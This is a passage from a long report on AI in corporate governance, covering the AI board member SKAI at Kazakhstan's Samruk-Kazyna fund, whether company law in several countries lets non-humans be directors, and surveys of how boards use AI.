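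It is unclear how much the AI board member shares with the managers' assistants. If a manager prepares an investment proposal with one part of SKAI and another part votes on it, both may use the same model and the same figures, so a mistake in either could be missed at both stages. Human directors who rely on management's data face a similar risk, but they can at least call a supplier or visit a plant to check.

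### The first meeting

SKAI attended its first board meeting on 17 October 2025. The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Zhakupov reported that production was on plan and that the group had used 99 per cent of the money set aside for large investment projects. Bektenov then raised the fund's support for domestic manufacturers, a government priority, and SKAI reported that purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75 per cent compared with the same period of 2024, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge (about 1.3 billion dollars at the time). SKAI also forecast that purchases for the whole year would far exceed the plan, taking into account a locomotive order from a manufacturer linked to the American company Wabtec.

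The 75 per cent rise is calculated correctly, but one of the supporting figures looks wrong. The fund's companies had signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, but the figure given for 2024 is 414 contracts with 516 producers. That would mean there were fewer contracts than producers in 2024 and that the number of contracts rose seventeenfold in a year. The same numbers appear in the fund's own account, Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The mistake could have come from SKAI, from the data it received or from whoever wrote the press release. Neither account mentions a director questioning the figure.

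Managers normally present results and directors question them. In both accounts, the board members asked about the progress of projects and Zhakupov answered, while SKAI supplied purchasing figures that any competent department could have prepared. Its forecast needed little foresight because it relied partly on a large order that the group already knew about. SKAI may have done more at the meeting than the press officers wrote down, but its only documented contribution was work that a well-informed assistant could have done.

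Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, described a larger role for SKAI. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The two official accounts do not mention any vote, by SKAI or anyone else. They report that the meeting ended with instructions to management to finish infrastructure projects on time and buy more Kazakh goods. Both instructions matched what the prime minister wanted, so a vote for them would reveal little about SKAI's independence.

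The fund has also not explained how the system votes. A language model produces text, so someone has to decide what question to put to it, which documents to attach and how to count a hedged answer. Polovinko pointed out that people would write SKAI's prompts (its instructions) and predicted that outsiders would never learn what they contained. The wording could matter a great deal, because a model told to check whether proposals break any rules will probably approve more of them than a model told to find the strongest reasons against them.

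### Six meetings out of seven

The chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025 lists SKAI in the attendance table with the human directors. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. Three of the four independent directors attended all 21 meetings that year, and the fourth missed two. A general note under the table attributes absences to "objective reasons" but doesn't explain why SKAI missed a meeting. The cause could have been a technical fault, a conflict of interest or a ballot that nobody filled in.

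The board held five of its 21 meetings in person and the other 16 by absentee vote. The fund doesn't report how many of the seven meetings after SKAI's election were absentee votes, but at least two must have been, because the board met in person only five times. SKAI missed only one of the seven meetings, so it took part in at least one absentee vote. The true number is probably higher, because the board spread its in-person meetings over the year and three of the seven meetings came in the last twelve days of December.

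An AI director's role is hardest to make out in absentee votes. At an in-person meeting, the other directors can hear the system's answer and ask it to explain. In an absentee vote, a director reads the papers alone and returns a signed form. For SKAI, an employee presumably enters the papers, reads the output and completes the form, and the other directors may see only the result. The fund has not said who does this or whether that person may correct an answer that looks wrong.

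The board considered 79 matters in 2025, including the 2026 budget, bond issues, and the purchase and sale of stakes in companies. It decides by simple majority after committees of directors have examined the issues. At the end of the year, SKAI was not listed on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, where much of the detailed questioning happens. The audit committee met 20 times and dealt with 51 matters, including the accounts, the internal auditors' work and the fund's anti-corruption measures. A system that can read thousands of pages quickly would seem more useful on that committee than in a final vote, but the fund's rules reserve the committee for independent directors with knowledge and practical experience of such work.

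There is no public record of SKAI voting against a proposal, but there is none of a human director doing so either, so the lack of a record doesn't show that SKAI always agreed with the other directors. The fund could show whether SKAI has dissented by publishing its minutes or just a count of SKAI's dissenting votes.

### Independent director or ordinary member?

*AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), an analysis by a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, reports that the fund notified the stock exchange that the government had elected SKAI specifically as an independent director. The October 2025 press releases also described SKAI as independent. The annual report, however, lists SKAI only as a "Member of the Board of Directors" and names four humans as the independent directors. The *Board of Directors* chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report for the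 same year lists eight board members at the end of 2025, including SKAI, and also counts only four as independent.

The fund did not explain the change. It may have dropped the label after the legal criticism, or the press office may have used "independent" in the everyday sense of free from human bias. In company law, independence depends on a director's ties. SKAI had no salary and no personal ties to management, but the fund supplied its data and a portfolio company ran its hardware. Whoever writes its instructions could also change them before a difficult vote. A human director under those conditions would have trouble qualifying as independent.

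The annual report also describes the AI's role as advisory. Its list of the board's improvements for 2025 includes using AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations "to support decision‑making". The sustainability report similarly calls SKAI a platform that the fund has "used in the work of" the board since September 2025. Yet the tables of board members in the same set of reports list SKAI as an elected director.

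The stock exchange, KASE, counted SKAI as both a director and a person. When the government elected Yerbolat Dossayev, a presidential official, to the board in December 2025, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) stated that the board now "consists of eight people", including SKAI. After Dossayev left, KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) put the number of people at seven, again including SKAI.

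### The dispute over Kazakh law

Kazakhstan's general company statute, *On joint stock companies* (2003), seems to bar SKAI from being a director. Ospanov quotes article 54(1), under which "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". Many other countries have a similar rule.

The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders raised the matter with the fund, which replied in writing. The fund relied on a special 2012 statute that governs it, and did not argue that SKAI was a natural person. Article 8(1) of the statute provides that the board "shall consist of the chairperson and members elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". The government is the sole shareholder and elected SKAI, so on the fund's reading SKAI is a member.

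That reply has some legal basis, because a special statute can override a general one. But article 2(3) of the special statute keeps the general company law in force for the fund except where the special statute provides otherwise. Ospanov argues that article 8(1) covers only who elects the directors, not who is eligible. If silence on eligibility displaced the general rule, the government could also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's domestic company law does not allow. The fund further weakens its case in its sustainability report, where it writes that its criteria for electing directors follow the joint-stock company law, the same law it told the minority shareholders was no obstacle.

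Ospanov's argument seems stronger. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator has also concluded that the appointment breaches national law. Birchall does not give the regulator's reasoning, though article 54(1) is the obvious ground. Birchall also does not mention any penalty or order to remove SKAI. The regulator was in an awkward position because the shareholder it was contradicting was its own government.

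#### What happens to the board's decisions

Even if the election was unlawful, the decisions that the board has taken since then could still be valid, and investors care more about those. The board can approve share sales, bond terms and the purchase of large stakes in other companies. Ospanov therefore concentrates on procedure and identifies three difficulties:

- Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions to anyone else. SKAI can't sign a ballot, and if an employee signs for it, a court might treat that as delegation.
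- Under article 58(4), an absentee vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum. It is unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts towards that number.
- SKAI has no legal personality, so it has no legal capacity to act as a director and cannot be held liable.

The first problem is the most serious because any method of recording SKAI's vote needs a human at some point. The fund could reply that the employee who records the vote only passes it on, as a secretary might type a director's letter. That defence would be stronger if SKAI's answer went straight into a log that nobody could edit than if an employee chose the question, interpreted the reply and ticked a box.

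The quorum problem probably matters less in practice. If all the human directors return their ballots and most of them agree, the decision has a quorum and a majority without SKAI. A court could then disregard the system's vote and let the result stand. The risk would be greater if the vote were close or if a court ruled that the board itself was unlawfully composed, since such a ruling could affect every decision, however large the majority.

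Very few people could bring such a case. Under article 58, a director who voted against a decision or did not take part in it may challenge it if it broke the rules of procedure. A shareholder may challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder or the company. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, and the human directors owe their seats to the same government. The minority shareholders who complained own shares in the fund's subsidiaries, not in the fund, so article 58 seems not to let them challenge its board's decisions. The lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the appointment is lawful.

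In December 2025, Ospanov described a legal challenge as a risk, and no lawsuit has become public since. He advised investors dealing with the group to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision SKAI took part in. He also suggested that buyers of the group's securities ask the authorities to confirm that such decisions are lawful. Both precautions take time and money, so the appointment could make the fund's business a little more expensive even if nobody sues.

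Parliament could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence to the fund's special statute. Kazakhstan passed a general law on AI soon after SKAI's election. Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025 and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). The law covers the development and use of AI systems, including their safety and transparency, but not who may sit on a board.

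### From quantum leap to pilot

By mid-2026 the official description of SKAI had become more cautious. Kazakhstan's state railway company, which the fund owns, was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong and had to describe its owner to investors. In *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of its draft listing document of June 2026, the company says the government appointed SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The October 2025 press release contained nothing about a pilot, although Khodjayev had mentioned a test. The filing gives no end date for the pilot and no method for judging whether it has worked.

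SKAI also became less prominent in news of the board's meetings. Astana TV's *Олжас Бектенов* (2026), which covers the meeting on 30 June, and Kazpravda.kz's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), which covers the one in August, do not mention it. The August report puts contracts with domestic producers at 694 billion tenge, up 32 per cent. SKAI had presented this kind of figure ten months earlier, but the report does not attribute these figures to it. Both reports are short and leave out most of the human directors too, so SKAI may well have attended. In September, Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026) still described it at a directors' meeting, appearing on a screen as a smiling young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns.

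On 11 November 2026 the National Security Committee's anti-corruption service detained the fund's chief executive, Zhakupov, along with the head of the railway company and others, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The authorities also detained managers of the uranium producer Kazatomprom. Some analysts quoted in Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) thought the damage was mainly reputational, while others blamed deeper faults in governance, including the fund's interference in its subsidiaries.

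The fund had promised that SKAI would reduce "the influence of the human factor" and make governance more transparent, but it would be unfair to count the arrests against SKAI without knowing whether the suspected offence involved anything that came before the board. A system that reads board papers can't detect an unrecorded bribe, but it could notice patterns in purchasing. On 1 December Tokayev complained that 57 per cent of the fund's purchases without competitive tender were deals between its own companies, and that the fund wrote the purchasing rules, did the buying and checked compliance. SKAI reported on purchasing at its first meeting, and the official accounts mention only good news on the subject.

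Tokayev made these remarks on the day the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, as the fund's new chief executive. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that Tokayev also criticised "ineffective boards of directors" and gave officials one month to prepare reforms. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, presents this as the latest of several attempts to overhaul the fund.

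SKAI probably still has its seat. The fund's website listed it as a member on the *Board of Directors* page after April 2026, before Zhakupov left as chief executive, and no public sign of its removal has appeared since. Zhakupov's departure does not end SKAI's term, because the government elects directors, for terms of up to three years. The government can also remove SKAI at any time, as it did Sharlapayev the day before it elected SKAI.

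## Must a director be a human being?

Company law in Germany, Australia and most of the United States allows only human beings to sit on company boards. Britain and Hong Kong let one company serve as a director of another, but generally require at least one human director as well. None of these laws allows an AI system to be a director, so the Kazakh rule that SKAI's election seems to have broken is ordinary. If an AI system could own property and make contracts in its own name, some of these laws would still exclude it, but others would not.

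### Boards that only people can join

The Delaware Code requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Delaware lets companies opt out of many of its other rules on boards in their charters, but this requirement has no such exception, so a company cannot waive it. A company can add further qualifications for its directors, such as owning shares.

Many other American states follow a model statute that the American Bar Association first published in 1950. Thirty-six jurisdictions have adopted all or part of it, according to Business Law Today's *The Model Business Corporation Act at 75*. The *Model Business Corporation Act (2016 Revision)* requires a board of "one or more individuals" and defines an individual as a natural person. It uses "person" more broadly, to include companies. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8.03*, in force in July 2026, has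 the same requirement.

Recent amendments have not loosened the American rule that directors must be human. Those in the winter issue of the MBCA Newsletter (2025) concern appraisal, which lets shareholders who object to a deal require the company to buy their shares at a fair price. In May 2025 a bill in the Texas Legislature proposed replacing "person" with "individual" in the rule on naming a new company's first directors, which would make the human requirement more explicit.

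German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. Sections 76 and 100 of the Aktiengesetz, the statute that governs these companies, require each member of either board to be "a natural person having legal capacity without any restrictions", in the English translation published by juris. This excludes companies and software, which are not natural persons, and children, who lack the full legal capacity to make binding contracts for themselves. According to DLA Piper, managing directors of a GmbH, the usual German form for a private company, must meet the same condition.

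Other parts of the German statute assume that board members are human. A company's business letters must give the family name and at least one first name of every member of the management board. New members must assure the commercial register that they have no disqualifying convictions. A program could produce that assurance, but it could not be prosecuted for giving false information, which is a criminal offence.

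Section 201B of Australia's Corporations Act, as published on AustLII, allows only "an individual who is at least 18" to become a director. ACC's *Directors' Duties in Australia* (2025) adds that the person must consent in writing before the appointment, and that at least one director of a private company must ordinarily live in Australia. A chatbot can write a letter of consent, but software cannot owe the legal duties that a director takes on by consenting.

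### Boards that can include a company

British law once placed no limit on corporate directors, which are companies that sit on other companies' boards. Since October 2008, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* has required every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence. The explanatory notes to the Act state that, once a company has its human director, its other directors can be any legal person.

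A company can hold that second seat because the law treats it as a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and defend a lawsuit. If a corporate director neglects its duties, the company it serves can sue it and recover money from its assets. A language model can produce a view on a board paper, which a company can't do by itself, but an AI system has no assets and no legal existence apart from its owner. As Mertens wrote on the Duke University blog, most countries admit only natural and legal persons to the board, and AI is neither.

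Countries that accept corporate directors often want them to name a human being. A French public company may elect another company to its board, but that company must name a human as its permanent representative, who attends the meetings and bears the same civil and criminal liability as a director would. Britain is moving in a similar direction. In *Companies House reform*, Mishcon de Reya expects that corporate directors will have to name a human officer whose identity the authorities can check.

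In 2015 Parliament voted to require every director of a British company to be a natural person, subject to exceptions. Section 156A, which contains the rule, would make any other appointment void and a criminal offence, but it is still in force only for limited purposes. As of August 2026, Companies House's official timetable for the reforms, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, gave no date for the restriction. Under the planned exception it describes, a company will be able to serve as a director only if it is a British legal person and all its own directors are human beings with verified identities. Corporate directors that do not qualify will cease to be directors a year after the section takes full effect.

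Since 18 November 2025 an individual may not act as a director without verifying their identity, and breaking the rule is an offence for both the individual and the company, according to Reed Smith's *Mandatory ID verification for directors and PSCs* (2025). More than seven million existing directors and people with significant control (PSCs) have had to start the same process. Although the reform was aimed at fraud and money laundering, a program could not meet the requirement because it has no identity to verify.

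Hong Kong's current company statute took effect on 3 March 2014, ten weeks before Deep Knowledge Ventures announced VITAL's appointment there. Under section 456 of the *Companies Ordinance*, a body corporate, such as a company, cannot be a director of a public company, a company limited by guarantee or a private company in the same group as a listed one. Other private companies may have corporate directors if at least one director is human. The Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Corporate directorship* says the human requirement is meant to improve transparency and accountability. A company that ignores an order to appoint a human director faces a fine of 100,000 Hong Kong dollars, plus 2,000 for each further day it fails to comply.

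Deep Knowledge Ventures had five human partners on its board, so it would have met that requirement with or without VITAL. The obstacle to making VITAL a director was that it was not a person of any kind. This distinction would matter if a legislature made AI systems legal persons, because they could then become directors in some places but still not in others.

| Law | Who can be a director now | Effect of making AI systems legal persons |
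|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Natural persons only | None |
| US Model Act | Natural persons only | None |
| Germany | Natural persons with full legal capacity, on both boards | None |
| Australia | Natural persons aged 18 or over | None |
| United Kingdom | At least one natural person; other legal persons may join | An AI could sit beside a human until section 156A takes full effect |
| Hong Kong | Natural persons only in public companies and listed groups; at least one in most other private companies | An AI could sit beside a human in some private companies |

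International standards leave the matter to national law. The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, a non-binding benchmark that many governments use for their own rules, contain no general rule on whether a board member must be human. They describe what a board should do, such as guiding strategy and monitoring managers, and are meant to fit countries with different kinds of board.

Romanova (2025), in *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods*, finds that no country has legislation on how autonomous AI systems may operate in corporate governance, and concludes that existing systems work practically "in a legal vacuum". Legislatures have not written rules for such systems, but the ordinary rules on directors still apply to a company that appoints one, and they do not allow the system to be a director.

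### Chief executives and other officers

The law is less strict about officers. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves their titles, duties and terms to the company's bylaws or its board, and it does not require officers to be natural persons. Because section 141 does require this of directors, a lawyer could argue that the legislature deliberately left the requirement out of section 142 and that Delaware therefore allows an AI chief executive.

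The rest of section 142 weakens that argument. It allows "the same person" to hold several offices and officers to resign in writing, and it provides for vacancies caused by death. A company might count as a person for these purposes, but software would not. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8.40* comes closer to an explicit requirement that officers be human. Every company must have a president, a treasurer and a secretary, and "the same individual" may hold more than one of these posts.

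A Delaware company would probably not break the law by naming a program as its chief executive. A court would more likely treat the program as a tool, despite its title, and look for the humans who gave it its powers. The company could keep operating in the meantime, because under section 142 a failure to elect officers does not dissolve it. This helps explain why companies can give out the title so freely.

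It is harder to make an AI system chief executive in Germany, because the head of a stock corporation's management is normally the chair of the management board, who must be human under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act. British chief executives usually sit on the board, so the rules for directors cover them.

Even where the law doesn't require officers to be human, other rules prevent an AI system from doing the whole job, including rules on signing documents. Delaware requires a company to have the officers it needs to sign share certificates and official filings. Under the *Model Business Corporation Act (2016 Revision)*, a signature can be an electronic symbol, but whoever signs must have a "present intent to authenticate or adopt a document". A program can attach the symbol, but it is doubtful that it can have the intent. The company could probably supply the intent itself by approving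 a class of routine documents in advance, as online shops do with order confirmations. This works less well for a merger or a large loan, because the other side will want to know who approved that particular document.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. If a listed company gave the title of chief executive to software, a human being would still have to certify the reports.

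Employment law and regulatory approval add further limits. Software cannot be a party to an employment contract, so a company that "hires" an AI chief executive either has a contract with a supplier or owns the program. The company cannot hold the software to account in the usual ways, such as withholding a bonus or dismissing it for misconduct. If the system fails, the company's remedy depends on the terms of the software licence. In many countries, banks and insurers also need official approval for their senior managers. In Britain, for example, regulators must be satisfied that a bank's proposed chief executive is honest, competent and financially sound before that person starts work.

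### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way for software to run a company without holding any office in it. The idea, which Bayern set out from 2014 onwards, uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business that does not need a board. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. The method has four steps:

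1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money, property and perhaps the program itself to the company.
4. The person leaves, so that the company has no members.

The company is still a legal person, so it can own a building, hire staff and sue a customer. Its operating agreement commits it to the program's decisions. The program would have no rights of its own, but it could use the company's. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted that such "algorithmic entities" were possible but considered them dangerous, partly because criminals could use them. Mertens notes that supporters expect the idea to work in countries with flexible rules.

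The most direct objection is that many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern replied that under a uniform act, which states can adopt, this is only a default that the operating agreement can override. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer answered that legislatures never meant to let a company exist with nobody behind it, and that courts should not read the statutes to allow it. Bayern's alternative for states that require members is to make two LLCs each the sole member of the other. This satisfies the wording of such a requirement, but a judge who thought the rule was meant to ensure a human owner would have little reason to accept it.

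It is also unclear who could enforce the agreement. Members can normally sue if someone breaks an operating agreement. Once the last member has gone, nobody inside the company has an interest in making it follow the program, and nobody has an obvious right to repair the program if the company starts losing money. Creditors could sue for what they are owed, and a court could close the company down. The company would also need people for tasks such as opening a bank account, since banks check the identity of those who control their customers.

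The statutes may well leave the gap that Bayern describes, but the argument depends on a court enforcing an arrangement that removes every responsible human, and judges would be very reluctant to do that. The arrangement also wouldn't make the software a director, because an LLC of this kind has no board. The LLC itself couldn't join the board of a Delaware corporation either, because it is not a natural person.

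Under Britain's current rules, a memberless American LLC, if it were valid, could apparently serve as a British company's second director alongside a human, because it would be a legal person. A program running the LLC would then control a vote on the board. The planned restrictions would prevent this by excluding foreign companies and requiring all of a corporate director's own directors to be human. They were designed to stop criminals from hiding behind chains of companies, but they would work equally well against memberless companies.

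#### Keeping the owners and removing the board

Shareholders who want software to run their company would be safer keeping their shares and giving up the board. Under the Delaware Code, a charter can give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". In a close corporation, a Delaware form for companies with few shareholders, the charter can let the shareholders manage the business themselves. The text in Justia's *2017 Delaware Code* (2017) makes those shareholders "subject to all liabilities of directors". Under the Model Act, the shareholders can all sign an agreement assigning the board's powers to someone else, as long as the agreement is not contrary to public policy.

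None of these provisions lets shareholders transfer the powers directly to a program, because a program is not a person. But three shareholders who manage a close corporation could agree to follow a program's recommendations on every purchase. Their arrangement would be much sturdier than a memberless company, because the owners could still amend it and a court would know whom to hold responsible. For the same reason, the owners would remain responsible for what the program did. The arrangement would be impractical for a large listed company, whose thousands of shareholders could never all sign.

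### A firm that supplies the directors

The American law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson want companies to be able to hire a firm as their director. In a 2017 post for Oxford Law Blogs, Bainbridge calls such firms board service providers and argues that rules limiting boards to natural persons prevent a useful experiment. A provider could fill one seat or, as he prefers, act as the whole board. It could employ full-time specialists and carry enough capital or insurance to pay for its mistakes.

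Bainbridge and Henderson were writing about human professionals, but a provider could also use AI. Suppose a British manufacturer has two directors, a human and a provider. The provider's system reads the board papers and recommends rejecting a new factory, and an employee sends that recommendation to the meeting as the provider's vote. The provider is legally a director, so it has fiduciary duties and the manufacturer can sue it for carelessness. This solves the main legal difficulty with an AI director, because the system is only a tool that belongs to a legal person.

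The software could still control a vote that nominally belongs to the provider, if the employee passes on whatever the system recommends. Britain's requirement for one human director would not necessarily prevent this, because it does not require a human majority. A company with one human director and three providers would comply, and the providers could outvote the human on everything.

Bainbridge wrote in 2017, after Parliament's 2015 vote, that providers would have been lawful in Britain "until recently". But section 156A has still not taken full effect, so a provider can hold a seat on a British board today, though not every seat. Providers would probably still be allowed under the planned restrictions if they were British companies with only human directors. The restrictions cover who sits on a provider's own board but not how it makes decisions, so a British company whose human directors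 never overrule their software would qualify.

In Delaware, a provider cannot be a director. It could instead put forward one of its employees for election, as investment funds often do, and let that person consult its AI system before each vote. The employee would be an ordinary human director with personal duties, and would be subject to the law's limits on following advice.

### Software that directors obey

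A person can have a director's legal responsibilities without a director's title. A de facto director is someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment, for example by attending board meetings and voting. A shadow director usually stays off the board but tells it what to do. In Hong Kong, according to Charltons' *New Companies Ordinance*, this means a person whose directions or instructions all or a majority of the directors are accustomed to follow. Such a person owes the company the same duty of care as an appointed director. British law has a similar definition but exempts advice given in a professional capacity.

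Both doctrines exist to catch people who hold effective authority while someone else has the title, and they apply only to persons. Section 156A of the *Companies Act 2006* preserves the liability of "a person" who purports to act as a director, or acts as a shadow director, without being eligible for appointment. An AI system could therefore dictate every decision a board makes and still not be a shadow director. Neither doctrine covers SKAI, although it attends meetings and is said to vote, which would be good evidence against a human whose appointment was invalid.

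The company that supplies the system is a legal person and could be a shadow director, depending largely on how closely it was involved. A developer that sells the same chatbot to a million customers does not know what a particular board has asked, and the answer depends heavily on the board's question and documents. It would be hard to call that answer the developer's instruction. The case would be stronger against a supplier that built a system for one company, set its goals, adjusted it after each meeting and knew that the directors always followed its recommendations. The supplier might reply that it gave only professional advice, but it is uncertain whether the exemption for such advice covers advice from software, which no professional may have read.

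VITAL shows how hard it could be to make such a case. The partners were in one sense accustomed to following VITAL, because it had a veto. But they had agreed to that veto, so Aging Analytics, the supplier, would have had a good argument that they were following their own rule. The veto also covered only investments. A court would have to decide whether obedience on that one subject was enough, and it might well be enough at a fund whose main business was investing.

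The person most at risk of becoming a shadow director is often whoever controls the AI system's instructions, rather than the software or its supplier. A founder might leave the board but still write the prompts for the system that advises it. If the founder tells the system to favour expansion, and the directors approve whatever it recommends, a court could treat the system as the founder's means of giving directions, much as it would treat a series of letters. The same reasoning could apply to a controlling shareholder who chose the system's goals, or to a chief executive who had no seat on the board but decided which documents the system received.

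Corporate directors and board service providers raise a similar problem, because the company holds the title but a human inside it may be making the decisions. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Michael Holland, a director of a company that was itself the only director of 42 others. Those companies had paid unlawful dividends, for which the tax authority wanted to hold Holland liable as a de facto director. The court rejected the claim by three votes to two. The majority held that Holland had acted only as a director of the corporate director, which did not make him a director of the 42 companies. On that reasoning, an employee who passes on an AI system's vote for a board service provider would probably not be a director of the client company either. The client's claim would be against the provider, so the amount it could recover would depend on how much money the provider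 had.

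## What do boards and chief executives use AI for today?

On most boards that use AI, directors or the managers who prepare their meetings put documents into a chatbot or a specialised program and read the result. These boards have not given the AI a seat, a vote or a title. Outsiders rarely see this use, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and from interviews with people who sell the software.

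### How many directors use it

Estimates of the share of directors who use AI range from 40 to 92 per cent. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 92 per cent of directors said they had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 69 per cent in 2025. *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), by Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute, puts the share at 66 per cent. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) puts it at 40 per cent, up from 35 per cent a year earlier, based on PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). OnBoard and Diligent, whose research arm is Diligent Institute, both sell software to boards.

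Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. OnBoard counted any board work, including tidying up minutes, while PwC asked about directors' oversight role. OnBoard also surveyed non-profit boards, where a director may also be the administrator. Wording made a large difference within the report from Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute too. In that report, 66 per cent of directors used AI for board work, but 40 per cent said their board did not use it at all to support oversight and strategic decisions, and only 3 per cent said it was fully embedded in that work. Many directors therefore seem to use AI individually while their boards do not use it as a group.

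The people who organise board meetings often don't know whether directors use AI. The accounting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers for *Board use of AI* (2026). At public companies, 71 per cent of respondents did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months. This result is consistent with either widespread private use or very little use.

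Board Intelligence, a London firm that sells board software, asked respondents about dividing decisions between humans and AI. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, announced that 84 per cent had discussed which decisions each should lead. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, reports that 49 per cent said their board was actively reviewing the matter, 34 per cent had discussed it without proposing changes, and 15 per cent had left it to management. Chandler describes the 49 per cent as having reached the implementation stage, but their boards could still decide that humans should lead every decision.

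| Survey | Sells board software? | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | Yes | 531 directors, executives and administrators; closed 1 June 2026 | 92% of directors used AI for board work |
| Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute | Diligent does | Over 200 directors of US public companies; autumn 2025 | 40% of boards used no AI for oversight |
| PwC | No; advises companies | About 600 directors of US public companies; published September 2026 | 40% used AI in their oversight role |
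| Deloitte | No; advises companies | Governance staff at 92 public and 14 private companies; March–April 2026 | 47% of public companies did not expressly support board use |
| Board Intelligence, in Pantelides | Yes | 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East; published June 2026 | 84% had discussed human-led and AI-led decisions |

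Executives are keener than directors for boards to use AI. *Board effectiveness* (2026), a PwC and The Conference Board survey of more than 500 executives, found that 99 per cent thought the board should be using AI for oversight. Such near-unanimous agreement suggests the question was easy to say yes to.

### Before the meeting

Boards most often use AI to summarise papers. In OnBoard's survey, 54 per cent of the directors who used AI had it summarise board papers or reports, rising to 62 per cent on commercial boards. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a fund services firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that in her experience boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes.

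Managers also use AI to write board papers. Board Intelligence sells a tool called Lucia that shortens reports and removes jargon. Shorter papers are welcome, but if a manager uses AI to cut forty pages to ten and a director uses it to cut those ten to one, software has twice selected what to leave out, and the director may not know about the first time.

AI can also help directors prepare questions. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) recommends asking it to point out missing information and draft probing questions for each agenda item. McEnteggart told Birchall that a director she had known for years had started asking questions they would never have asked before. In OnBoard's survey, 33 per cent of AI-using directors used it to anticipate the board's questions and prepare responses. That wording also covers chief executives preparing to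 answer their boards.

More of them, 40 per cent, used it for research or data analysis. Bana and Julka suggest that directors use AI to compare management's account with public filings, industry benchmarks and past board papers, which may reveal unnoticed inconsistencies. This could do more to make a board independent of management than any summary. But few companies report anything like it. In Deloitte's survey, 12 per cent of respondents at companies worth more than 10 billion dollars said their boards used AI to analyse competitors, and none at companies worth between 2 and 10 billion said so. Most respondents did not know whether their boards did.

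### Simulated critics and colleagues

Directors and executives also use AI to challenge their plans. Birchall reports that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks AI to argue against every deal. Brian Stafford, the chief executive of Diligent, sees this as a way to avoid awkward arguments, since no director has to play devil's advocate against a colleague's plan. But an AI system's objection has no effect unless somebody takes it up, whereas a human director who thinks the price is too high can vote against the deal and ask for the minutes to record their dissent.

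One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, the kind who buys a stake in a company and campaigns for changes such as new directors or the sale of a division. In April 2026 Diligent announced a product that can do this, an assistant for directors called AI Board Member, which has no board seat or vote. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Diligent Debuts AI Board Member, Agentic GRC Workforce at Elevate 2026* that general release would follow in the autumn. The assistant reads board papers, committee minutes, policies and past decisions, along with public filings, news and figures from similar companies. According to Diligent, a director can then ask it questions and have it answer as a "digital activist", a long-term investor or a cyber expert. The version in Diligent's *See AI Board Member in action* (2026) also writes personal briefings and follows competitors' results between meetings.

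Stafford expects such simulated specialists to replace some outside advisers, and says clients have asked for a Middle East expert, a sustainability expert and a futurist. He also told Birchall about a chief executive who wanted to replace a couple of directors with the product and asked whether it could cost half what he paid them. "I want to make them nervous," the chief executive said. He was half joking, and Stafford is selling the product, but the story shows that a chief executive could use AI to put pressure on the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

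Some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions, according to Stafford. He did not name any companies or explain how the replicas work. Minutes seldom record who said what, so a replica based on them would imitate a director poorly, though emails or transcripts might improve it. An accurate replica would help a chief executive more than the board. A chief executive who knows that one director will object to a plan's debt and another to its timing can fix the plan, or can write the board paper to hide those problems.

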